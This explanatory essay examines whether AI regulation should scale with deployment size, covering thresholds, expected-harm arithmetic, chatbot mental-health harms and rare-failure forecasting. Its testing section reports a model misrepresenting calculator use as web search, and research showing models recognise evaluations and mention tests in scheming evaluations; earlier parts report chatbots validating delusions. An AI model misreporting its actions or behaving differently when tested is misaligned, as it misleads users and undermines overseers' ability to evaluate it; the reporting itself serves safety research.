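# Scale and safety in AI governance: whether larger deployments call for stricter regulation

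## What scale means and how a regulatory threshold works

Several governments use size to decide which artificial intelligence systems their rules cover. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts extra duties on the makers of general-purpose models (those that can do many tasks and go into many products) if training took an unusually large amount of computation. California and New York have since passed laws with a similar threshold. Other rules apply based on what a model can do or what it is used for, regardless of its size. These different approaches raise the question of whether the law should require more of a chatbot's maker if the chatbot has more than a billion weekly users than if it has a thousand.

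Deployments of the larger size now exist. CTV News reported that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced in July 2026 that its models had more than one billion active users and more than two million business customers. The comparison is useful because the two chatbots share one model, one training run and one set of faults, and differ only in how many people use them. Real cases are seldom that simple, partly because people use the word "scale" for at least four different quantities.

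### Four things called scale

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Reach* is the number of people who directly use a model or service in a given period. *Developer size* means staff, revenue or research spending. *Dependence* is the extent to which other products and institutions would stop working or work badly if the model failed.

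These four measures tend to rise together. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that more compute generally yields a more capable model, and that people use more capable models more widely and rely on them more. But the measures are only loosely linked, so it matters which one a law uses.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) raises the case of a company that trains an enormous model and keeps it in-house to make money on the financial markets. The model could be trained with more compute than any other in the world and still be used by only a few dozen employees.

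Developer size can also diverge from the other measures of scale. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by an expert group that the state's governor convened, cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small firm with a hugely influential model, and adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also had rather few employees at the time. A rule based on staff numbers could miss all four and catch a large manufacturer that is only trying AI out. A start-up can also serve a very large public without training a model, by hosting somebody else's.

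Dependence is the hardest of the four to see from a user count. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the European Commission's research service, count only people who interact with a model directly. They exclude anyone who merely reads AI-written text or receives an automated decision, since otherwise every internet user would count. That choice is sensible, but it can leave out people served through APIs (application programming interfaces, which let one program send requests to another). A developer who calls a model through an API counts as one user, even if an app with a million customers runs on those calls. OpenAI reported earlier in 2026 that its APIs were processing more than 15 billion tokens, or word fragments, a minute. The same announcement reported 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, but a regulator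 can't tell from that figure who is served by the API traffic.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) write in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that when one leading model underlies hundreds of applications, a bias in its output can appear in hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. They also point out that a small system deep inside critical infrastructure may matter more to society than a compute-intensive model that few institutions have adopted.

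### The parts of a threshold

*The California Report* defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anyone who exceeds a set value of some quantity receives closer scrutiny. American law has many such thresholds. For example, businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from record-keeping duties under the Fair Labor Standards Act, and banks with $250 billion or more in assets face heightened supervision by the Federal Reserve.

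A regulatory threshold has to specify what is measured, where the cut-off lies, who does the measuring and when, and what duties follow. The AI Act's main threshold for general-purpose models is 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The provider calculates the compute and has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold. The duties include testing the model, assessing and reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against theft.

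Heim and Koessler argue that a legislator should start from the risk, ask which models could pose it, and only then choose a metric to identify those models, set a cut-off and decide on requirements. *The California Report* gives the same advice with examples. Head count or revenue makes sense if the aim is to spare start-ups, test results suit a rule against misuse, and a measure of downstream impact suits a rule against large-scale disruption.

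Counting users requires a definition of "user". Röttger and colleagues would count anyone who sends more than *N* requests to a particular model within a time *T*. They suggest a month for *T* and a value of *N* above one, so that a single visit does not count. OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, but Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that OpenAI acknowledges in its own research that one person with several accounts, devices or cookies can appear more than once. Such duplicates could determine whether a service near a legal threshold exceeds it, though they hardly matter for a service far above it.

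The measures also become available at different moments, and to different people:

| Measure | When someone can first know it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | The developer; the data-centre operator can verify it |
| Developer size | Before training | The developer, from its accounts and budget |
| Capability | After training, from tests | The developer; outside testers can repeat the tests if they have access |
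| Reach | After release | Whoever hosts the app or API |
| Dependence | After others have built on the model | Nobody in full; each host sees only its own customers |

A law can require a precaution only if the developer learns in time to take it. A developer can know before a training run that it will cross a compute threshold, and so can secure its computers before the run starts. Download figures come only after the model is released, when it is too late to handle the training data differently. This is the main reason Heim and Koessler prefer compute to user numbers as a first test, though they suggest adding user numbers later to catch the most widely used models.

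Who decides whether a company meets a threshold matters just as much. *The California Report* points to an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, which resulted in widespread "null compliance". Still, measuring reach seems to require some reliance on companies. Röttger and colleagues considered public signals such as downloads, search volume and press coverage, but rejected them all because they measure popularity and cannot show how many people use a given model in a given month. They propose that hosts above a certain size report monthly user counts, which the authority would add up for each model.

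Thresholds become outdated, so legislators usually provide for revising them. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the European Commission can amend the AI Act's thresholds itself, while California's law requires only an annual reassessment. Thresholds also encourage people to stay below them to avoid regulation. In a 2023 summary of expert workshops on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), Toner and Fist cite finance as a warning. American financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, so some customers split large payments into smaller ones.

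Regulating without a stated threshold also has drawbacks. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". Developers cannot plan for criteria they have not seen. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also argue for bright lines in *Beyond FLOPs*, though the rest of their article argues against using compute to draw them.

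### A closer look or the full duties

Laws that use the same measure and threshold can have very different effects. One law might use the threshold only to select systems for closer review, while another imposes its full set of duties on any system that crosses it.

Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds used mainly to select which AI models get closer scrutiny. They draw on environmental regulation, where the US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds some concentration and carries out a thorough risk assessment only if it does. For AI, crossing the compute threshold would trigger notification, testing and risk assessment, perhaps with a few precautions in the meantime. The results would then determine which safeguards the developer must keep. In general, a crude measure should trigger only light, reversible duties, and heavier duties should depend on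 a measure closer to the actual danger.

Reviewing the models above a threshold more closely corrects only one of the two mistakes a threshold can make. Regulators can exempt a harmless model that falls above the threshold, but they don't review a dangerous one that falls below it. A legislator who worries mostly about missing dangerous models therefore needs either a low threshold or another way to bring models under review.

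Toner and Fist describe a choice between a narrow definition with extra criteria that bring in further models, and a broad definition from which companies can earn an exemption. The broad definition covers more models, but it requires many more companies to show that they should be exempt. The AI Act has elements of both designs. A model above the compute threshold is presumed to pose the risk in question, and its provider takes on the corresponding duties, but the provider may argue that the model does not pose that risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold after weighing other criteria, including the number of users.

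### Rules based on scale, capability and use

A *scale-based rule* takes effect when a quantity such as training compute, users, revenue or research spending passes a set value. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute, for example, would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They based the threshold on the company because some risks, such as poor vetting of staff or the theft of a secret algorithm, are not specific to any one model.

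A *capability-based rule* applies when tests show that a model can do something specific, such as find exploitable flaws in software. A *use-based rule* depends on what a system is used for, such as hiring or medical triage. Lawmakers often call this approach "risk-based". Colorado's legislature took this approach in a 2024 law on systems that make or heavily influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing.

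Compute and capability rules treat the two chatbots from the beginning identically, because they are the same model. A use-based rule could put heavier duties on the copy with a thousand users than on the copy with a billion, if the first screened job applicants and the second suggested recipes. Only a rule that counts users separates the two directly. A revenue rule would probably separate them too, if the billion users brought in money.

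### Whether reach belongs in the test

The EU's AI Act treats both reach and capability as factors in systemic risk. It defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, can significantly affect the EU market or society, and can spread widely. According to the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, such risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach". Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs that precede a law's binding articles. This one also lists other influences, including how reliable and autonomous the model is, which tools it can operate and whether people can remove its safeguards.

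The rest of the Act treats capability and reach less evenly. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, a model should count as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or a significant effect on the internal market because of its reach. Yet the binding definition ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Röttger and colleagues read these passages as allowing reach to be one criterion among several. Hacker and colleagues conclude, with some regret, that advanced capability is still necessary. On their reading, an older model with very many users could cause great harm and still fall outside the definition, as long as the newest models posed no greater risk of the same kind.

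The argument for counting reach starts with the point that if each use carries a small chance of harm, more uses mean more harm. Röttger and colleagues add that some harms arise only when a system has many users. A chatbot that leans to one side of a political question will sway a few people if it has a thousand users, but it could shift public debate if it has many millions, even if the model is not especially capable. They think harms of this type are almost certainly happening already. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who oppose broad regulation, make a related point about security. Once hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies rely on one system, a single successful attack on it could disrupt many others, even if the model could not cause a catastrophe on its own.

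One objection to this is that reach is a poor guide to danger. Röttger and colleagues themselves concede that reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one account, and he could get it on a service with a thousand users. A user threshold would also not cover the in-house trading model.

Some go further and suspect that the largest providers may be the safest. Much of the cost of testing a model does not depend on how many people use it, so a large provider can spread that cost over more customers and hire specialists a start-up cannot afford. Better models may also be more accurate and harder to trick, which would lower the chance of failure per use, while wider reach raises the number of uses. Heim and Koessler acknowledged this in 2024 and said that nobody had the data to tell which effect was stronger.

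If the suspicion is right, exempting small firms needs a justification other than their safety. Hacker and colleagues accept that sparing small firms disproportionate costs is a legitimate reason for a size threshold, but they insist on keeping that reason separate from any judgement about risk.

Large providers don't necessarily do everything they can afford to do. ARI, which campaigns for binding rules, wrote in 2026 that all three leading developers had recently weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises. ARI's claim weakens the case for trusting a company because it is big, but it involves no comparison with smaller firms, so it cannot show that smaller firms would have kept their promises any better.

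## How wide use turns small failure rates into many harms

Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer once in every million uses, and each user asks it ten things a day. With a thousand users it fails about once in a hundred days. With a billion users it fails ten thousand times a day, although it is the same model with the same fault. The sum behind both figures is:

*expected harm = number of uses × chance of failure per use × average harm per failure*

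The last term averages over harms as different as a spoiled dinner and a death, so it makes sense to calculate the total separately for each kind of harm. The result is also a long-run average, so it is the same whether failures are spread evenly over the year or concentrated in one week. Which pattern occurs depends on whether the failures share a cause.

The count and the rate have to be in the same unit, but some researchers measure per conversation and others per user. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and looked for ones that could leave a user with false beliefs about reality. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations had severe potential to do so. At that rate, a service that handles 100 million conversations a day would have somewhat fewer than 100,000 of them daily. The researchers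 mostly could not see whether these conversations actually misled anyone.

### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the percentages of weekly users who show possible signs of psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania (abnormally high mood and energy), of suicidal planning, and of unusually strong attachment to the chatbot. The post gives only percentages, but Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had claimed 800 million weekly users earlier the same month.

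| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

One person can show several signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once. Multiplying by 52 to get a yearly figure would overcount even more, because many of the same people presumably come back each week. If the percentages have held, the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI now reports would include 840,000 people in the first row and 1.8 million in the second.

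OpenAI warns that these conversations are so rare that small changes in method can move the figures a lot. It compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose OpenAI's detection system caught every real case of psychosis or mania but also wrongly flagged one in 2,000 other users. False alarms would then account for 0.05% of users and real cases for only 0.02%, so the true number would be 160,000 people instead of 560,000. A real system will also miss some cases, which would raise the true number. OpenAI's post gives no rate for either kind of error, and Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) point out in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* that nobody outside the company has verified the figures.

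### From distress to harm

ChatGPT has not necessarily harmed any of these people. Some share of any population is in distress in any given week, so a service with 800 million users will include many people in distress. The figure could still be 0.07% even if ChatGPT answered every one of them as well as a good psychiatrist would. OpenAI counted people whose messages showed possible signs of an emergency, whatever they had come for, so Windows Central was wrong to say that 560,000 people were turning to the chatbot for mental health help.

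Getting from distress to harm takes two more factors:

*people harmed = users × share in distress × chance of a bad response × chance that the bad response makes them worse off*

On the third factor, OpenAI reports that an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, cut responses that fell short of the company's own standards by 65% to 80%, depending on the topic. This is a relative change, and OpenAI doesn't state how common such responses were before or after the update.

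In the post's tests, the updated model met OpenAI's standards in 92% of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, against 27% for the previous version. The remaining 8% can't be multiplied by 560,000 to conclude that 45,000 people a week receive bad responses, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that they centre on cases its existing models were not yet handling well, and that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

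Nobody seems to have a good estimate of the last factor. If 5% of the 560,000 people got a bad response and one in a hundred of those ended up worse off, ChatGPT would harm 280 people a week. If the figures were 1% and one in a thousand, it would harm about six. These figures are invented, but both pairs fit everything OpenAI has published, and the results differ by a factor of fifty. Neither calculation counts people whom a good response may help, for example by getting them to a crisis line.

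### What evidence would show causation

To show that a chatbot caused harm, researchers need to compare people who received a particular kind of response with similar people who did not. Most existing evidence lacks that comparison.

In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (2026), Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues analysed 185 reports that a support group had collected through its website. About half came from the affected people and half from relatives, partners and others. Raters found delusions in 102 of the reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the beliefs. Four reports described a death by suicide. The reports are alarming, but they come only from people who sought somewhere to report harm. They can suggest what to investigate, and Morrin and colleagues claim no more than that.

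Hospital records make it possible to calculate a rate, because the number of patients searched is known. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 patients at an American medical centre and found 28 (0.013%) whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened a psychosis. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a similar search by Danish researchers through the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, 38 of whom seemed to have suffered negative consequences from chatbot use.

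The Danish figure works out at 0.07%, which matches OpenAI's percentage for psychosis and mania only by coincidence. The Danish figure is a share of psychiatric patients whose chatbot use a clinician happened to record, while OpenAI's is a share of all ChatGPT users in one week, most of whom are presumably not psychiatric patients. Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's numbers, which seems wrong for the same reason. They count apparent harm in records covering more than three years, while OpenAI counts distress in a single week.

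Medical notes also leave open whether chatbot use leads to mental illness or mental illness leads to chatbot use. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of AI-associated delusions, concludes that no reported case has established causation. The chatbot may have set off the psychosis, made it worse, or become something the patient had delusions about. Bergson and colleagues judged that chatbots had made psychosis worse in 18 of their 28 patients and set it off in three, but they relied on clinicians' notes, without the chat logs. Diel and colleagues cite a study that followed people over time and found that poor mental health predicted later problematic chatbot use, but not the reverse. If unwell people use chatbots more, chatbot use and mental illness would be correlated even if chatbots had no effect on mental health.

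Following users for longer helps only partly. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and tried to survey them again about a year later. Only 439 answered, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. The study links sustained companionship to lower well-being and corrects statistically for the people who dropped out. But participants chose for themselves whether to keep using the service, so whatever led some of them to continue may also have affected their well-being.

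Random assignment deals with this because any differences between the groups beyond chance then come from the chatbots. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering chatbot, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. This method works for common effects such as feeling that other people are hard work. It would not work for psychosis, since at a rate of 0.07%, a sample of 1,400 would contain about one person showing signs of it. And no ethics board would let researchers assign a suicidal person to a worse chatbot.

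A large provider could measure a safeguard's effect more closely than anyone else has. Suppose OpenAI gave a new safeguard to ten million randomly chosen users two weeks before it gave it to another ten million. At a weekly rate of 0.07%, about 7,000 people in each group would show signs of psychosis or mania in a week, enough to compare how their conversations went. To compare hospital admissions as well, the company would need some users' consent to link their chats with their medical records. A service with 10,000 users would have about seven such people in a week, too few for the study.

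### The suits by US states

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI over the same harms, each in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. They are therefore closer to one set of allegations than to eight separate findings.

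The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe, above all for children. They say that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that the states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards.

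According to Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect. Levy (2026) quotes the company in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* as wanting policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company."

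Florida sued OpenAI in June, and Texas followed on 23 October. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reports that Texas wants a court-appointed evaluator to approve every new OpenAI model. California's attorney general sued in November, accusing the company of deceptive safety claims and of developing models that could endanger the public, according to *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026).

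These are allegations, and even if the states prove every case, the cases will not yield a failure rate, because nobody chose them to represent ChatGPT's users. A court could also find that OpenAI misled parents without deciding how often the chatbot harms anyone. Many complaints against one company do not show that its product is unusually dangerous. The states say ChatGPT has nearly half the American market, so it would attract about half the complaints if all chatbots were equally risky. ChatGPT featured in 126 of Morrin and colleagues' 185 reports, and they think this may reflect its market share.

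### More harm, safer users

A provider's total harm and the risk to each of its users can move in opposite directions. Compare two services, with invented numbers:

| | Smaller service | Larger service |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 100 million |
| Serious harms per 100,000 users a year | 5 | 1 |
| Serious harms a year | 500 | 1,000 |

The larger service has ten times as many users and a fifth of the failure rate, so it causes twice as much harm in total, but each user faces a fifth of the risk. It is therefore the safer choice for a teenager, even though a newspaper counting victims would find more of them among its users.

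Total harm falls only if the failure rate shrinks by a larger factor than the number of users grows. OpenAI's figures provide a rough example. A 65% cut in the rate of bad responses leaves 35% of the original rate, while growth from 800 million to 1.2 billion weekly users multiplies use by 1.5. The total number of bad responses would then be about 53% of what it was, assuming that the average person uses the service as much as before and is in distress as often. User growth would cancel the improvement only if ChatGPT reached nearly three times its 2025 number of users.

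A regulator cannot tell from either number what would happen without the larger service. If its extra 90 million users would otherwise have used services as risky as the smaller one, they would have suffered 4,500 serious harms a year instead of 900. If they would otherwise have used no chatbot, all 900 are additional. A rule that punished a provider just for a high total could therefore push people towards more dangerous products.

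Benefits also grow with use. Aarhus University's researchers found patients who used chatbots to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely, and Diel and colleagues cite reviews that see promise in chatbots as clinical tools. If the average use does more good than harm, the total net good grows in proportion to the number of uses. This is a strong argument against limiting the number of users, but a much weaker one against requiring safeguards, because a safeguard that works removes some of the harm and leaves most of the benefit. If it also removes some benefit, say by refusing harmless questions about medicines, that loss should count against the safeguard. The people who benefit are also often not the people who are harmed, so a net benefit overall does little for a family that has lost someone.

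### When a safeguard is worth its cost

Suppose a safeguard costs a fixed amount F a year, however many people use the service. It lowers each user's yearly risk of some harm by an amount r, and H is the value society puts on avoiding one such harm. With N users, it prevents N × r harms a year, so it is worth having when

*N × r × H > F, or N > F / (r × H)*

If F is $10 million, r is one in 100,000 and H is $1 million, the safeguard is worth $10 a year to each user and pays for itself at one million users or more. It would be worth a tenth of its cost at 100,000 users and a hundred times its cost at 100 million.

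If a safeguard instead costs c per user, its total cost is N × c, and the expected harm it prevents is N × r × H. The number of users cancels out, so the safeguard is worth having when c is less than r × H, which is $10 in the example. Whatever the number of users, a safeguard that costs $4 a user is worth having and one that costs $15 is not. Many real safeguards have both fixed and per-user costs. With a fixed cost of $10 million plus $4 a user, each user adds a net $6 of value, and the break-even point rises to about 1.7 million users.

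A large number of harms does not by itself justify stricter duties for a big service, since the cost of preventing them may have grown just as fast. The case for size-based duties therefore depends mainly on fixed costs, which do not grow with use.

The formula can help even when nobody knows r, as is usual given the state of the evidence on causation. A $10 million safeguard against a $1 million harm has to prevent ten harms a year to justify its cost, whatever the size of the service. In a service with a billion users, that means sparing one user in 100 million, and a regulator might reasonably expect that of a decent safeguard without waiting for a definitive study. In a service with a thousand users, it means sparing one in 100, which is plausible only if the service is very dangerous to begin with.

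A safeguard also breaks even with fewer users when the service is more dangerous. If a companion app for lonely teenagers is so carelessly designed that the same $10 million would cut the risk by one in 10,000, the safeguard is worth its cost once the app has 100,000 users. A threshold based only on user numbers, set at one million, would exempt the app at that size.

### The person harmed by a small service

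Someone whose delusions worsen after talking to a chatbot suffers just as much if the chatbot has 5,000 users as if it is ChatGPT. A rule that protects only ChatGPT's users looks unfair, and this objection seems right when it comes to compensation. The cost formula gives no reason for a small company to pay less to a person it has injured.

Prevention is harder because someone has to pay for it. If the $10-million-a-year safeguard were compulsory at 5,000 users, it would prevent one harm every twenty years, at a cost of $200 million. The operator would almost certainly shut down instead. Whether that was good or bad for its users would depend on what they turned to next.

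Someone who rejects adding up harms across users can hold that every user has a right not to face more than a certain level of risk, whatever it costs to protect them. That view leads to the same limit on risk per user for all services, and a small company that could not meet it would have to close. A legislator could adopt this limit and still require more of large services, since some further safeguards will usually be worth their cost only at scale. The cost argument also supports requiring some safeguards of small companies, because any safeguard with a low enough cost per user is worth having at their size too.

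### Why a large provider may still need a duty

Large providers may often be safer because they can spread the fixed costs of safety work over more users. OpenAI used more than 170 clinicians in its mental health work, some to write model answers and others to rate responses. Because OpenAI had 800 million users, the cost per user must have been tiny.

The law may not be able to rely on large providers to buy enough safety voluntarily, even if they buy more than small ones. A company compares the cost of a safeguard with its own expected losses, such as damages and lost customers, and these may be only part of the harm. If the company in the running example expects to bear a tenth of the harm, it would buy the safeguard voluntarily only once it had ten million users, although the safeguard is worth having from one million.

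At 800 million users, the company would buy that safeguard even if no law required it, but some safeguards are more expensive. One that lowers risk by the same one in 100,000 is worth $8 billion a year at that size, and the company would pay at most $800 million for it. At one million users, the figures are $10 million and $1 million. The gap between what the safeguard is worth and what the company would pay grows in proportion to the number of users, and so does the good that a well-chosen legal duty can do.

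It is unclear what share of the harm companies bear. The state suits could raise that share if the states win. Customers may do little to raise it, because they don't always notice the harm or mind it. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, judgements or actions. A company that relies on customer ratings to guide changes could make its product worse and see the ratings improve. But OpenAI made its October 2025 changes a year before the eight states sued, so reputation, private lawsuits or concern for users evidently had some influence.

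### Which duties have fixed costs

What the work consists of mostly settles how its cost grows:

| Duty | How the cost grows |
|---|---|
| Outside audit of safety procedures | Mostly fixed for each company, higher if its organisation is complex |
| Red-teaming (paying people to try to make a model misbehave) | Mostly fixed for each model version, higher with more languages and features |
| Test conversations and guidance from clinicians | Fixed, apart from updates |
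| Automatic detection of users in distress | Fixed to build, then a small cost per message |
| Human review of flagged conversations | Per user, with a minimum for round-the-clock cover |

Audits and red-teaming are therefore good candidates for duties that begin at some size. Human review mostly isn't, because its cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of users. If a provider with 800 million users had staff spend ten minutes a week on each of the 560,000 people in OpenAI's first category, it would need about 2,300 full-time reviewers. A service a tenth of the size would need about 230, at the same cost per user, so if the review is worth its cost at one size, it is worth it at the other. Very small services are an exception, because keeping one person on duty at all hours takes at least four or five employees, even though a service with a thousand users would flag somebody less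 than once a week.

Hacker and colleagues rely on the same reasoning when they argue for sparing small AI firms because the costs would be disproportionate. This justifies exempting small firms from duties with high fixed costs, but it doesn't support a blanket exemption.

A fixed cost also doesn't have to fall on each small company separately. If a hundred services with 100,000 users each had to develop the $10 million safeguard themselves, they would spend $1 billion in total for protection worth $100 million. If they shared one safeguard, they would spend $10 million plus the cost of fitting it into each product. Many small chatbots already run on a large company's model, so a safeguard that the large company trains into the model can reach their users too. The relevant user count for that safeguard therefore includes everyone who relies on the model, even people who have never heard of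 the company that made it.

Where a small company does have to pay for compliance by itself, a sharp cut-off can discourage it from growing. A service about to gain its millionth user would face a new bill of $10 million a year, or $10 per user. If it earns less than that per user, it will do better to stop growing or split into two services. Legislators can reduce this incentive by phasing duties in over a range of sizes or by giving growing companies a year or two to comply, but both approaches leave some users unprotected in the meantime.

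## What testing misses and wide use reveals

The expected-harm formula includes the chance of failure per use, which a developer can only estimate from tests before release. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 independent tests of a new chatbot and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, each test passes with probability 1 − p, and all 1,000 pass with probability (1 − p)^1000, which is 5% when p is about 0.3%. At any higher rate, a run with no failures would be less than 5% likely, so the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.3%.

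Statisticians call the general version the *rule of three*. After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. The three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For the chatbot, the test results are consistent with anywhere from zero to three million failures in a billion uses.

A failure that happens once in a million queries will almost certainly get past the 1,000 tests:

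| Queries | Chance of seeing the failure at least once | Expected number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 3 million | 95% | 3 |
| 1 billion | Practically 100% | 1,000 |

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) puts the usual test set at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. A fault can therefore go unseen in testing and then occur every day after release, even if neither the model nor its users have changed.

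### Why more tests may not be enough

The rule of three also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which they often don't. Testers tend to pick hard or hostile questions, and they can only write tests for problems they have thought of. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1, the model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. OpenAI named this behaviour "calculator hacking" but was not tracking it at the time, and running more tests for other faults would not have revealed it.

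Models can also often distinguish tests from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and ordinary use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It often relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. In tests for scheming or cheating, references to a possible test appeared in GPT-5.2's written reasoning in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

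If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its test results will overstate how well it behaves in use. More tests of the same kind will only make the developer more confident in those inaccurate results.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, developed a method for forecasting rare failures from a test set in which none occurred.

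A single answer to a query is either harmful or not, but the probability of a harmful answer can be anywhere from 0 to 100%. If someone asks a model the same question 10,000 times and gets three harmful answers, the question has an *elicitation probability* of about 0.03%. A test that asked it once would almost certainly have recorded a pass. Evaluators can use elicitation probabilities to identify which passes were close to failing.

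Most of the danger usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of queries will tend to contain worse ones. Jones and colleagues found that the highest values grow in a regular way. The pattern is easiest to see with invented numbers:

| Queries | Highest elicitation probability | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
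| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the number of zeros halves. To turn this pattern into a straight line, the researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). The score of the worst query among n queries then rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in n. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to the number of queries they expect after release.

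The justification comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, those values approach one of three patterns as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, whose tail gives the straight line. They chose it partly by analogy with how regularly models improve with more training. The assumption is reasonable, and they checked it against data but did not prove it.

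From the line they calculate three measures of risk:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries. It roughly measures how well the best attempt to misuse the model would work.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some level, such as 50%. It counts queries that bring out the behaviour routinely.
- *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one harmful answer if the model answers each query once: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

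Aggregate risk can be high even when the risk from each query is low. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiment, Jones and colleagues chose ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics, and had a model write 100,000 queries on each. They measured how likely several Claude models from 2024 were to produce a particular harmful sentence or keyword in reply. They used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to make forecasts, then compared the forecasts with the results for much larger sets. Their baseline was a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

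| Measure | Size of the larger set | Average error, straight line | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 10,000 to 90,000 | Factor of 47 | Factor of 235 |
| Behaviour frequency | Share of all queries | Factor of 6 | Factor of 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk | 10,000 to 500,000 | Factor of 19 | Factor of 330 |

The forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. Since the average error was 47 even with 72% of forecasts that close, some of the misses must have been enormous. They mattered less than their size suggests because most of the probabilities were tiny. Mistaking one in a billion for one in a million is an error of a factor of 1,000, but neither probability would worry someone expecting 90,000 queries. On average, forecast and truth differed by less than two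 percentage points.

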